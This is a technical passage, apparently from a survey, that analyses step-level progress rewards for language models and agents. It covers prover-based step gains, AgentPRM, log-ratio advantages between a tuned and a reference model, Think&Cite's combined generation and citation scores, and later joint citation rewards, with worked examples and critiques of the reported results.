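C is a positive constant and η is the learning rate. The variance is large when the prover's gains differ widely among the steps the policy might write from a node. The second term is positive when steps that are good for one model tend to be good for the other.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a step with a value of 0.05 or one with a value of 0.10. Its own gains for these steps are −0.025 and +0.025. If the policy is its own prover, the bracket is 0.00125. With the best-of-4 prover, the gains differ by 0.16 instead of 0.05, which raises the bracket to about 0.0083. If a prover instead favors the step with the lower value, with gains of +0.02 and −0.02, the bracket is −0.0001 and the bound guarantees no improvement.

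The bound does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy. A weaker prover can help if it succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones. The theorem assumes exact values and a policy that can adjust its probabilities separately at every node. Under these assumptions, rewarding gains produces the same update as rewarding values, so the theorem is not evidence for preferring gains.

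The team first tested the idea on a toy task, in which a small network had to produce a hidden five-token sequence somewhere within ten tokens. The prover's strength was a single adjustable number, and the policy started equivalent to a prover of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, training reached perfect accuracy in under 1,000 iterations, while training on the outcome alone needed more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped, and outside that range the gains were close to zero at most nodes.

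### Results with Gemma models on MATH

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. They compared beam search, guided by an effective reward computed with a best-of-4 prover, with best-of-N sampling scored by an outcome reward model. The beam search sampled three candidate steps from each node in the beam.

The beam search was 8 to 10% more accurate, depending on the model. It matched the accuracy of best-of-128 with a fifth of the compute for the 2B model, half for the 9B and two thirds for the 27B. These are the 1.5- to 5-fold savings in the abstract, but a passage in the body of the paper gives 10-fold and 5-fold savings without explaining the difference.

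Part of the improvement came from better scoring and part from searching step by step. The new verifier beat the outcome reward model by about 4% when it was used only to choose among 128 complete answers from the 9B model. Beam search with the effective reward was about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search on value alone.

The choice of prover affected the results as predicted. For the 2B policy, the best-of-4 prover beat the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers at every beam size. Another experiment used best-of-4 versions of the 2B, 9B and 27B models as provers. The 2B policy did best with the 9B prover and the 9B policy with the 27B prover, but the 27B policy gained more from the weaker 9B prover than from the 27B prover. That comparison used only a beam size of 16, so it shows that a weaker prover can be better, but not how often.

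In reinforcement learning, the 2B policy reached the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the training samples. Its final accuracy was about 7% higher, and the 9B policy improved by a similar amount. The best prover for both policies was the 2B model from before reinforcement learning. The policies soon outperformed it, but a fixed verifier based on it continued to help.

The policies trained with step gains also produced more varied solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy trained with step gains solved more problems than the model before reinforcement learning, while the policy trained only on outcomes solved fewer. This is probably because an outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed answer, including the good ones, whereas a step gain can reward a good step in an answer that later goes wrong.

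Search used an α of 0.5 with the two smaller models and 0.2 with the largest, while reinforcement learning used 5.0 with the 2B model and 3.0 with the 9B model. A weight tuned for search is therefore a poor starting point for training. The experiments also cover only one family of models and one mathematics dataset, and Setlur and colleagues leave open how to update the prover as the policy improves.

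### AgentPRM: learning value and step gain together

Completions are harder to obtain for agents, which are language models that act over several turns, for example by clicking through a website. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train one model M to predict the value of each node, but penalize errors in the step gain as well. For each node, the loss is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M(s_t) - \hat V(s_t)\big)^2 + w\,\Big(\big[M(s_t) - M(s_{t-1})\big] - \big[\hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})\big]\Big)^2$$

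$\hat V$ is the training label, and the weight w was 1 in the experiments. Suppose the labels for two neighbouring nodes are 0.5 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.7 are both 0.1 too high, but the predicted gain is correct, so the second term is zero. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.5 are also off by 0.1 each, but they show a loss of 0.1 instead of a gain of 0.1, which the second term penalizes.

Xi and colleagues argue that agents need the gain term because a useful action can temporarily lead away from the goal, such as visiting a login page before posting a comment. This argument works better against measuring distance from the goal than against estimating value, since an accurate value already reflects that logging in is necessary. The gain term may help simply because it makes the model more accurate about small differences between neighbouring nodes. During search, Xi and colleagues use only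 the model's ordinary output, so a node gets no bonus for a recent gain, whereas with the effective reward it does.

The labels come from complete runs, with no extra completions from intermediate nodes. The method, temporal-difference learning with generalized advantage estimation, combines the model's current predictions with the outcome of the run. Without discounting, the label for a node is:

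$$\hat V(s_t) = M(s_{t-1}) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\,\big(M(s_{t+k}) - M(s_{t+k-1})\big)$$

The actual outcome replaces the prediction for the last node, and λ was 0.95. Suppose the predictions along a run are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the next action ends the run. If the run succeeds, the label for the second node is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.3 = 0.96. If it fails, the last difference is −0.7 and the label is 0.06. A single label is therefore almost as extreme as the outcome, and the model learns intermediate values by averaging over many runs.

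Xi and colleagues tested the method on WebShop (a simulated online shop), BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) and TextCraft (based on Minecraft recipes). The table gives scores for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model when beam search kept eight nodes and tried eight actions from each. The BabyAI scores are average rewards, and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
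|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The benefit was large on WebShop and TextCraft but negligible on BabyAI, with 90 to 100 tasks in each test set. On GSM8K, AgentPRM scored 73.4%, against 72.9% for the outcome reward model and 71.2% for value only. In best-of-N sampling on the three agent tasks, AgentPRM was about eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers. Removing the gain term lowered performance in both best-of-N and beam search. This is more direct evidence for the term than the comparison with other scorers. Reinforcement learning with AgentPRM was also steadier and reached higher scores on BabyAI and TextCraft.

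The new labels also beat completion-based ones, which used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many sampled tokens. In the same beam search, the scores were 76.0 against 70.5 on WebShop and 73.4 against 70.1 in mathematics. This comparison probably understates how well completion-based labels can perform. They were hard labels, set to 1 if any of 16 completions succeeded, so their average follows the best-of-K formula with K = 16. A node with a success rate of 0.3 gets a 1 in 99.7% of cases and a node with 0.4 in almost 100%, which hides the difference between them. The completions also started from only one run per task, while the new labels were learned from 16 runs per task.

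### Reading progress from two models' probabilities

The second procedure compares a reference language model with the same model after reinforcement learning has tuned it. It uses no completions and trains no reward model. If the tuned model gives a token a higher probability than the reference does, training has favoured that token, presumably because it tends to lead to reward.

The derivation starts from a common training objective, which subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference:

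$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_{t-1})}\right]$$

Each step $a_t$ is now a single token, $r_t$ is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's distribution has moved.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected total after writing token a at node s, counting later rewards and later penalties. At each node, the best policy maximizes

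$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, gives:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log Z(s)$. Putting this back into the quantity being maximized cancels $Q^*$ and leaves $V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$ as the value of the node. The result is:

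$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

The log-ratio times β is therefore the token's advantage. If the next node depends only on the text written so far and the only reward comes at the end, then $Q^*(s_{t-1},a_t) = V^*(s_t)$ for every token before the last. The advantages then telescope, so their sum is the cumulative progress $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_0)$. For a finished answer, the sum is the outcome reward minus $V^*(s_0)$.

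These values are not plain success rates, because they include the penalty. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, applying the formula for $V^*$ backwards from the end of the answer gives:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\big(1 - p(s) + p(s)\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

Here p(s) is the chance that the reference model finishes correctly from s. The reference model therefore serves as the prover, and V* is an increasing function of its success rate. Suppose β = 0.5 and a step raises p from 0.30 to 0.60. V* rises from 0.54 to 0.79, and the tuned model writes this step 1.66 times as often as the reference does. The two models' probabilities for the step are enough to compute the gain in V*, which is 0.5 × log 1.66 = 0.25. A step that lowers p from 0.30 to 0.20 becomes 0.78 times as likely, and V* falls by 0.12. Think&Cite, a system for writing text with citations, scores text with a weighted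 sum of such log-ratios.

The result assumes that the tuned model is exactly optimal for its objective and that the reference is the model used in the penalty. Real training stops well short of the optimum. When the assumptions fail, the sum may not match the outcome and may reward length instead. The log-ratio of the tuned model to any different model is positive on average over text the tuned model writes, so longer answers tend to have higher sums.

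### When the environment is random

An agent's next node also depends on what a user replies or what a tool returns. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log-ratio still equals the advantage in this case, though the advantages no longer telescope. The derivation above doesn't assume that the next node is certain, because $Q^*$ can be an average over all possible replies.

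Suppose an agent at a value of 0.5 searches for a flight. Half the time it finds a seat and the value becomes 0.8, and otherwise the value becomes 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the search has an advantage of +0.1 whatever the result, while the change in value is either +0.3 or −0.1. The sum of the advantages therefore measures the agent's decisions, which makes it more useful for judging the agent. Cumulative progress also includes the agent's luck, so it is more useful for deciding which of several partly finished attempts to continue.

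Many current training methods have no KL penalty and instead "clip" each update, which limits how much it can change a token's probability. Oh and colleagues argue that their result covers these methods too. They show that if the ratio of the two models' probabilities stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2. This result is weaker than the one for the penalty, because two models can be close together without their log-ratio being an advantage. Also, clipping normally limits the change from the latest version of the model, so after many small updates the model can be far from the original reference.

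### Tests of the log-ratio on agent tasks

Oh and colleagues had two models attempt each task eight times and used the log-ratio, which they call progress advantage, to pick one attempt. The tasks came from WebShop, a test of multi-turn tool use (BFCLv4), a set of simulated office and travel tasks (AgentDojo), and the airline part of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

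| Method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| One attempt without random sampling | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Best score based on the model's own confidence | 31.4 | 55.8 |
| Log-ratio | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| At least one of eight attempts succeeds | 45.4 | 67.5 |

ThinkPRM was trained on mathematical reasoning, so its weak results on agent tasks are not surprising. The log-ratio's improvement came mainly from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCLv4, it scored the same as a single attempt without random sampling, and on AgentDojo it scored lower than that attempt with both Gemma (43.3% against 48.5%) and Qwen (91.8% against 94.8%).

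The team also compared the log-ratio with AgentPRM, which they trained on WebShop themselves. With Qwen2.5-7B, the log-ratio picked a successful attempt on 35% of tasks and AgentPRM on 33%, a difference of two tasks out of 100. After further reinforcement learning on WebShop, the log-ratio reached 38%.

A second set of tests used AUROC to measure how well the score predicted whether a finished attempt had succeeded. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The log-ratio's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87 on airline tasks with four different models, and between 0.66 and 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the same attempts from a written prompt, did worse on most of the airline comparisons but better on most of the retail ones, where it reached 0.90 with one model. There are only 50 airline tasks,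 and for one model the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim that the improvement is statistically significant in general.

A model pair can also score text generated by other models. The Gemma4-4B pair predicted the success of two Qwen models on the airline tasks with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. Another test used the lowest-scoring step in each of 184 failed multi-agent runs as the guess for the decisive error. On one of the test's two parts, this method did nearly as well as a system trained specifically to find such errors. All these tests used finished runs, so they don't establish how well the log-ratio guides a search in progress.

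### Combining the tokens and choosing the reference

The log-ratio gives one number per token, and these numbers have to be combined into a score for each step and then for the whole run. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of operations such as the mean, minimum, maximum and last value, and the best choice varied with the task and the model. On airline tasks, the best predictor of success was the highest token score in each step, averaged over steps. On retail tasks, the best predictor was the lowest token score in the last step, perhaps because a single final action often decides the outcome there.

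The main results are optimistic because they use the best combination for each setting, and the highest of 25 noisy scores on 50 or 100 tasks will partly reflect luck. When the team fixed one combination for all the best-of-eight tests, the log-ratio's average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, which was still the best. For predicting success, it worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the Claude judge. Even the fixed combinations were chosen for their average rank on these same tests. The paper is also inconsistent about which combination it fixed for best-of-eight: the text gives the mean over tokens and the maximum over steps, while a table caption gives the last value for both. Anyone who adopts the method should choose the combination on separate tasks.

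The reference model is a bigger difficulty. Companies rarely release the exact checkpoint that served as the reference in training, so most of the experiments used the base model from before any instruction tuning. The log-ratio then includes everything that changed between the two releases, such as tone and formatting. Oh and colleagues advise against a reference too far from the tuned model, because these general differences dominate, or too close to it, because there is little signal. They also tried mixing the weights of the base and final models to create an intermediate reference. Simple averaging mostly made the score worse, while a method designed to reduce conflicts between the two sets of weights usually improved it.

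A controlled experiment shows how much the right reference can matter. It used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on two puzzle games, so the true reference was known, and tested how well each reference could choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, the log-ratio with the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. With the base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points, and a simple mixture of base and final weights recovered about 60% of the difference. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references improved on random choice by similar amounts but stayed far below the best possible result. The advantage leaves out luck, so it can't identify which of several equally sensible attempts happened to succeed.

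## Scoring the text and its citations together

An answer that cites sources can fail in its text, its citations or both, and improving one does not always improve the other. In *C²-Cite* (2026), for example, a model cited more accurately than a comparison model but gave slightly less correct answers on one benchmark. *Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) scores both. Its tree search ranks each partial answer by the sum of a generation score for the text and an attribution score for the citations. Li and Ng call both scores progress rewards because each covers everything written since the question, not only the latest sentence. However, neither score is cumulative progress in the sense used so far, and small details of the formulas can change which sentence ranks highest. Li and Ng released the paper in December 2024 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2025.

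### One round of the search

Each step in Think&Cite is one sentence with its citations. The policy follows a prompt with four worked demonstrations and receives no extra training. One demonstration answers the question "Who set the record for longest field goal?", which has one answer for the NFL, the American professional league, and another for football at any level. A round of the search runs as follows:

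1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows the highest UCT scores down to a node, with an exploration constant of 0.2.
2. Planning: the policy outlines the next sentence in the form of a search query, such as "record for longest field goal".
3. Retrieval: a search tool returns the three best-matching passages, each 100 words long.
4. Reflection: the policy checks whether the passages help. In the demonstration they don't, so it decides to look for the NFL record and sends a new query. It can do this up to ten times.
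5. Writing and citing: the policy writes a sentence and cites one to three passages. Here it writes that Matt Prater set the NFL record at 64 yards, which was still true in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the system searches.
6. Scoring: two models score the partial answer, and the search adds their scores to get the reward.
7. Backpropagation: the search updates the visit counts and average rewards from the parent back to the root.

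Each round repeats steps 2 to 6 three times, once for each child the search adds to the selected node. The search runs for at most 30 rounds, and the tree has at most six layers. It scores each new node from the text already written, without generating trial completions.

### The two formulas

The generation score comes from a preference-tuned model, which has learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Li and Ng use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Salesforce tuned with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. For sentence $y_k$ in an answer to question $x$, the log-ratio is:

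$$\ell_k = \log\frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. As the previous section showed, the log-ratio times β equals the step gain if the tuned model is optimal. The generation score after $t$ sentences is a weighted sum:

$$R_g(s_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} w_k\,\ell_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{|y_1 \dots y_{k-1}|}$$

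The bars stand for the length of the text before sentence $k$, presumably in tokens.

The attribution score comes from an entailment model, which decides whether the cited passages support a sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are necessary. A citation counts as necessary if the sentence's passages together support it and the other passages alone would not. The attribution score is the F1 of the two over all sentences so far, and the reward is the plain sum of both scores:

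$$R_a(s_t) = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad R(s_t) = R_g(s_t) + R_a(s_t)$$

The attribution score measures the average quality of the citations on the path, so it doesn't measure how far the answer has progressed. A path with one well-cited sentence scores 1, the same as a path with six.

As printed, the precision rule can also give a supported sentence the same attribution score as an invented claim. Suppose a first sentence cites two passages, and either one would support it alone. Neither citation counts as necessary, because the sentence is still supported when one is removed. Precision and the attribution score are then both 0. The prompt tells the policy to cite only as many passages as the sentence needs, which should make such cases less common.

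### A worked example

Suppose the first sentence gives Prater's NFL record and cites a passage that supports it. The search then adds two candidate second sentences:

- Fact: "The record at any level is 69 yards." The cited passage supports this.
- Filler: "Kicking a ball that far takes great leg strength, precise timing and years of dedicated practice." The cited passage does not support this.

In this invented example, the first sentence has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 2.0, the fact has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 1.0, and the filler has 20 tokens and a log-ratio of 7.5. The filler's log-ratio is high because preference tuning often favours smooth, general prose.

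On the fact node, both sentences have support and both citations are necessary, so the attribution score is 1. On the filler node, recall and precision are both one half, so the attribution score is 0.5.

The generation score is harder to calculate because the first weight is undefined. No text comes before the first sentence, so its weight would be one divided by zero, whether length is counted in tokens or sentences. The README for nusnlp's released code, *Think&Cite*, lists the two scoring models but doesn't explain the weights, so anyone who reuses the system should check how the code calculates the first one.

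The table compares four ways to handle the weights:

| Weighting | Generation score: fact | Generation score: filler | Total: fact | Total: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 3.00 | 9.50 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Printed weights, without the first sentence | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Length includes the current sentence | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Whole sum divided by total length | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.82 |

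The filler scores higher than the fact under the first two weightings, and lower under the last two. The third weighting is probably the smallest fix to the printed formula, and the examples below use it.

### Problems with the generation score

The weights stop the sum from telescoping, so a gain followed by an equal loss no longer cancels out. Suppose two 20-token sentences have log-ratios of +4 and −4, in that order. With the repaired weights, the score is 4/20 − 4/40 = +0.10. If the loss comes first, the score is −0.10. A path can therefore keep part of the credit for an early gain that it later loses.

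Early sentences also get larger weights. If every sentence has 20 tokens, the printed weight falls from 1/20 for the second sentence to 1/100 for the sixth, so the same log-ratio counts five times as much in the second as in the sixth. Dividing the whole sum by the total length would avoid this by giving every token on the path the same weight, and the score would measure average progress per token.

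Falling weights keep the generation and attribution scores roughly in balance as an answer grows, an advantage Li and Ng don't mention. The attribution score is an average, so a single unsupported sentence lowers it less in a long answer, and the generation weights shrink at a similar rate. Suppose all sentences are equally long, each has one citation, and all the earlier ones have support. With the repaired weights, an unsupported sentence beats a supported one only if its log-ratio is higher by more than 1 per token, whatever its position. Without weights, the text would count for more and more as the answer grew.

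The two scores are also on different scales, since the attribution score lies between 0 and 1 while the generation score is unbounded. If two nodes differ by more than 1 in generation score, their citations can't affect which one wins. Li and Ng's derivation multiplies each log-ratio by β, but the final formula leaves β out. This wouldn't matter if the search used only the generation score, because it would rescale every node's score equally. But when the two scores are added, it changes their relative weight. With β = 0.1, all the generation scores in the table would be a tenth as large, and the fact would win under every weighting except the first.

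A more basic problem is that the generation formula leaves out the retrieved passages. The policy has them in its context when it writes, but the formula compares the probabilities two models give the sentence based only on the question and the earlier sentences. Suppose that, without the passage, the tuned model gives the correct token "69" a probability of 2% and the reference model gives it 4%. That token then contributes log 0.5 = −0.69. If both models were given the passage and assigned "69" a probability of 90%, it would contribute 0. The generation score may therefore favor general statements a model can make from memory over specific facts it has to look up.

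The Sokoban experiments showed that the choice of reference model also affects the score. Li and Ng name the tuned model in their setup but not the reference model.

### Results on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5

Li and Ng tested the system on ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. It has three parts:

- ASQA has 948 ambiguous questions whose answers should cover several readings.
- QAMPARI has 1,000 questions whose answers are lists.
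- ELI5 has 1,000 "how", "why" and "what" questions.

The answer score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the output. On ASQA, this is exact-match recall, which looks for the reference answers word for word. The table gives percentages, with citation recall before citation precision:

| System | ASQA answers | ASQA citations | QAMPARI answers | QAMPARI citations | ELI5 answers | ELI5 citations |
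|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think&Cite with GPT-4o | 50.1 | 89.5 / 87.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 / 52.8 | 25.9 | 85.6 / 80.2 |
| Think&Cite with Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2 | 82.3 / 80.6 | 25.7 | 40.5 / 43.1 | 17.4 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| GPT-4o, best of four by citation recall | 42.1 | 83.4 / 82.3 | 32.6 | 33.1 / 32.8 | 19.4 | 68.2 / 65.7 |
| GPT-4o with passage summaries, full text on request | 48.1 | 73.1 / 72.8 | 38.2 | 39.2 / 40.6 | 20.1 | 69.2 / 66.2 |
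| VTG, an earlier system with two verifiers | 41.5 | 86.7 / 80.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 / 46.9 | 16.7 | 82.6 / 71.6 |

With GPT-4o, Think&Cite beat every other system on every measure. VTG runs on the older text-davinci-003, so its comparison with Think&Cite reflects differences in both method and model.

The best-of-four row is more informative. This method uses the same policy and chooses among four complete answers by citation quality alone. On ASQA, it raised citation recall from 68.5% for a single answer to 83.4%, but raised the answer score only from 41.3% to 42.1%. This very simple method therefore achieved most of the improvement in citation recall but less than half of the improvement in the answers. However, Think&Cite can retrieve new passages after each sentence and consider up to 90 candidate sentences, so the two methods didn't have equal budgets.

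The citation results may also flatter Think&Cite, because ALCE grades citations with the same entailment model that guides the search.

Li and Ng report that Think&Cite averaged 96 seconds and 1,547 generated tokens per ASQA question, compared with 76 seconds and 1,057 tokens for VTG. Citation recall rose from 83.5% with at most ten rounds to 89.5% with 30, then fell to 87.0% with 40. The main results use a limit of 30 rounds, the best of the four tested on ASQA, so they may be slightly optimistic. Retrieving more passages and allowing more reflection also helped only up to a point.

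### What the ablation can show

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system at a time and measure what changes. Li and Ng did this with GPT-4o on ASQA:

| Version | Exact-match recall | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.1 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| Without tree search | 42.1 | 78.2 | 75.0 |
| Without reflection | 46.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| Without the generation score | 47.1 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
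| Without the attribution score | 46.7 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

Removing tree search had the largest effect, but it also removed the reflection that takes place during the search. Removing reflection alone lowered exact-match recall by 3.6 points, slightly more than removing either score did.

Removing the attribution score lowered citation recall by 8.2 points, as expected. It also lowered exact-match recall by 3.4 points, about as much as removing the generation score did. Sentences that a passage supports are more likely to contain the right facts, so the attribution score probably improves correctness as well as citation. The generation score also helped both measures, despite its problems. Li and Ng don't report repeated runs or confidence intervals for these figures, so the difference between 47.1% and 46.7% is too small to interpret.

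The ablation doesn't test the claim that progress scores are more reliable than scores for single steps. Every version with a search, in both the main paper and the appendices, scores the whole path rather than only the newest sentence. A fair test would keep the policy, the search and the number of rounds the same, but replace the generation score with the newest sentence's log-ratio and the attribution score with that sentence's citation F1.

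In the worked example, scoring the whole path and scoring only the newest sentence would both choose the fact. When each new sentence is scored alone, with its log-ratio divided by its own length, the fact gets 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 and the filler gets 0.38 + 0 = 0.38. The earlier sentence is the same for both, so scoring it can't favour either one. The methods are more likely to disagree about nodes with different parents. If a path has an unsupported first sentence and a supported second one, the newest sentence gets a perfect citation score, while the whole path gets 0.5. This is a plausible reason to score the whole path, but the paper includes no measurement of how much it helps.

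### Other ways to combine two scores

The plain sum is only one way to combine the scores. With the repaired weights, the fact node has a generation score of 0.25 and an attribution score of 1.0, while the filler node has 0.45 and 0.5. Five rules give these results:

| Rule | Fact | Filler | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.25 | 0.95 | Fact |
| Weighted sum, 0.75 for generation and 0.25 for attribution | 0.44 | 0.46 | Filler |
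| Product | 0.25 | 0.23 | Fact |
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.45 | Filler |
| Threshold: generation at least 0.2, attribution at least 0.8 | Pass | Fail | Fact |

A weighted sum makes the trade-off between generation and attribution explicit. The filler scores 0.20 higher on generation and 0.50 lower on attribution, so it wins only if generation has more than 2.5 times the weight of attribution. Developers can choose the weights using separate questions, but they have to choose them again if the tuned model or the reference changes, because the typical size of the log-ratios changes too.

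The product avoids this problem, because multiplying every generation score by ten would leave the ranking the same. However, the product works only if both scores are positive, and a log-ratio can be negative. If both nodes had a generation score of −0.20, the fact would get −0.20 × 1.0 = −0.20 and the filler −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10, so the filler would rank higher because its citations are worse.

The minimum is meant to stop a strong score from hiding a weak one, but it works only if both scores use the same scale. In the example, the generation score is lower for both nodes, so the citations have no effect. One remedy is to convert the generation score $R_g$ to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-R_g})$. The generation scores become 0.56 and 0.61, the minimums become 0.56 and 0.50, and the fact scores higher. The conversion also keeps the product positive.

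A threshold prevents good prose from making up for bad citations, but it doesn't rank two nodes that both pass or both fail. Early in a search, every candidate may fail, leaving nothing to guide the search. A search could instead discard nodes with poor citations and rank the rest by generation score, but it would still need a fallback for when no node passes.

A weighted sum of two scores on the same scale is probably the easiest of these rules to use in a search, since it ranks every node and its weights make the trade-off between the scores explicit. A threshold is better when an unsupported claim is unacceptable however good the rest of the answer is.

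### Joint rewards in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects combine answer and citation scores mainly to train models with reinforcement learning, not to guide a tree search. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports. The main reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for each question that a judge model checks. Three smaller rewards cover formatting, the number of searches and citations. The citation reward is a weighted sum:

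$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\bar F_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$\bar F_1$ is the average F1 over the report's claims. For each claim, the judge gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for support and 1 or 0 for relevance. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited labels that match a passage the model retrieved.

Both nodes in the field-goal example cite real passages, so both get the full 0.4 for format. The fact node scores 1.0 and the filler node 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, a smaller gap than in Think&Cite. If the filler sentence had no citation and the judge decided it didn't need one, it would get full marks and the two nodes would tie at 1.0. Think&Cite treats a sentence without a citation as unsupported, so recall would stay at one half while precision rose to 1, for an attribution score of 0.67. The rule in *DR Tulu* avoids penalizing sentences that need no source, but only if the judge recognizes them.

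*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its judge may rate a statement as fully supported if a passage supports "most information" in it, a looser standard than entailment.

The citation reward may have contributed little to the results of *DR Tulu*. Shao and colleagues split one training run into a branch with the reward and a branch without it, and the two performed about equally well. They attribute the gains to the rubric reward. Both branches continued from the same run, so the comparison can't show whether the citation reward mattered earlier in training. In their main run, they switched the citation reward off after 650 steps.

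Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, provide the most direct comparison of combination rules. They trained agents on questions that need several linked web searches but have a short, checkable answer. A model first breaks each question into factual statements. The citation score is the share of these statements that meet three conditions: the agent names the people, places or things involved, the cited pages support the statement, and other supported statements link it to the final answer. The team then divides this share by the highest one among the attempts at the same question. With the outcome reward $R_o$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the scaled citation score written as $\hat R_c$, the total is:

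$$R = (1 - \alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\hat R_c$$

The product in the second term acts as a gate, because a wrong answer gets nothing for its citations. With α = 0.3, a correct answer gets between 0.7 and 1.0, depending on its citations. The team compared this rule with one that adds the citation score for every attempt, right or wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model on four tests of web search:

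| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward only (α = 0) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Gated, α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Gated, α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Gated, α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| Citation score added for every attempt | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

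Adding the citation score for every attempt left the model worse on all four tests than it was before reinforcement learning. The gated rule with α = 0.3 gave the best results on all four.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to their training algorithm, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question and reinforces attempts that score above it. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and earns 0.85, one wrong attempt with good citations earns 0.30, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.14, so training makes the wrong attempt more likely too. This happens most often early in training, when few attempts are correct. With the gate, the wrong attempt earns 0 and falls below the average.

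The gate requires a known answer, so a search on a new question can't use it directly. If an estimate of correctness replaced the known answer, the gate would be only as reliable as that estimate. The experiment is also weaker evidence about Think&Cite than it may seem, because a search that ranks nodes doesn't reinforce every candidate that scores above an average.

*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds instead. The model writes a first attempt, labels the errors in its citations and then writes a correction. In reinforcement learning, the correction earns +1 if its citation F1 is at least 0.8 and its answer score is at least 0.45, and −1 otherwise. A correction with a citation F1 of 0.79 therefore gets the same −1 as one with no valid citations. The first attempt has lower thresholds, 0.7 and 0.4.

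A second reward partly makes up for this by measuring progress from the first attempt to the correction. It gives +1 if neither score fell and −1 if either did, so better citations can't compensate for a worse answer. Copying the first attempt unchanged also earns +1, although the training examples for the earlier, supervised stage had to improve on both scores.

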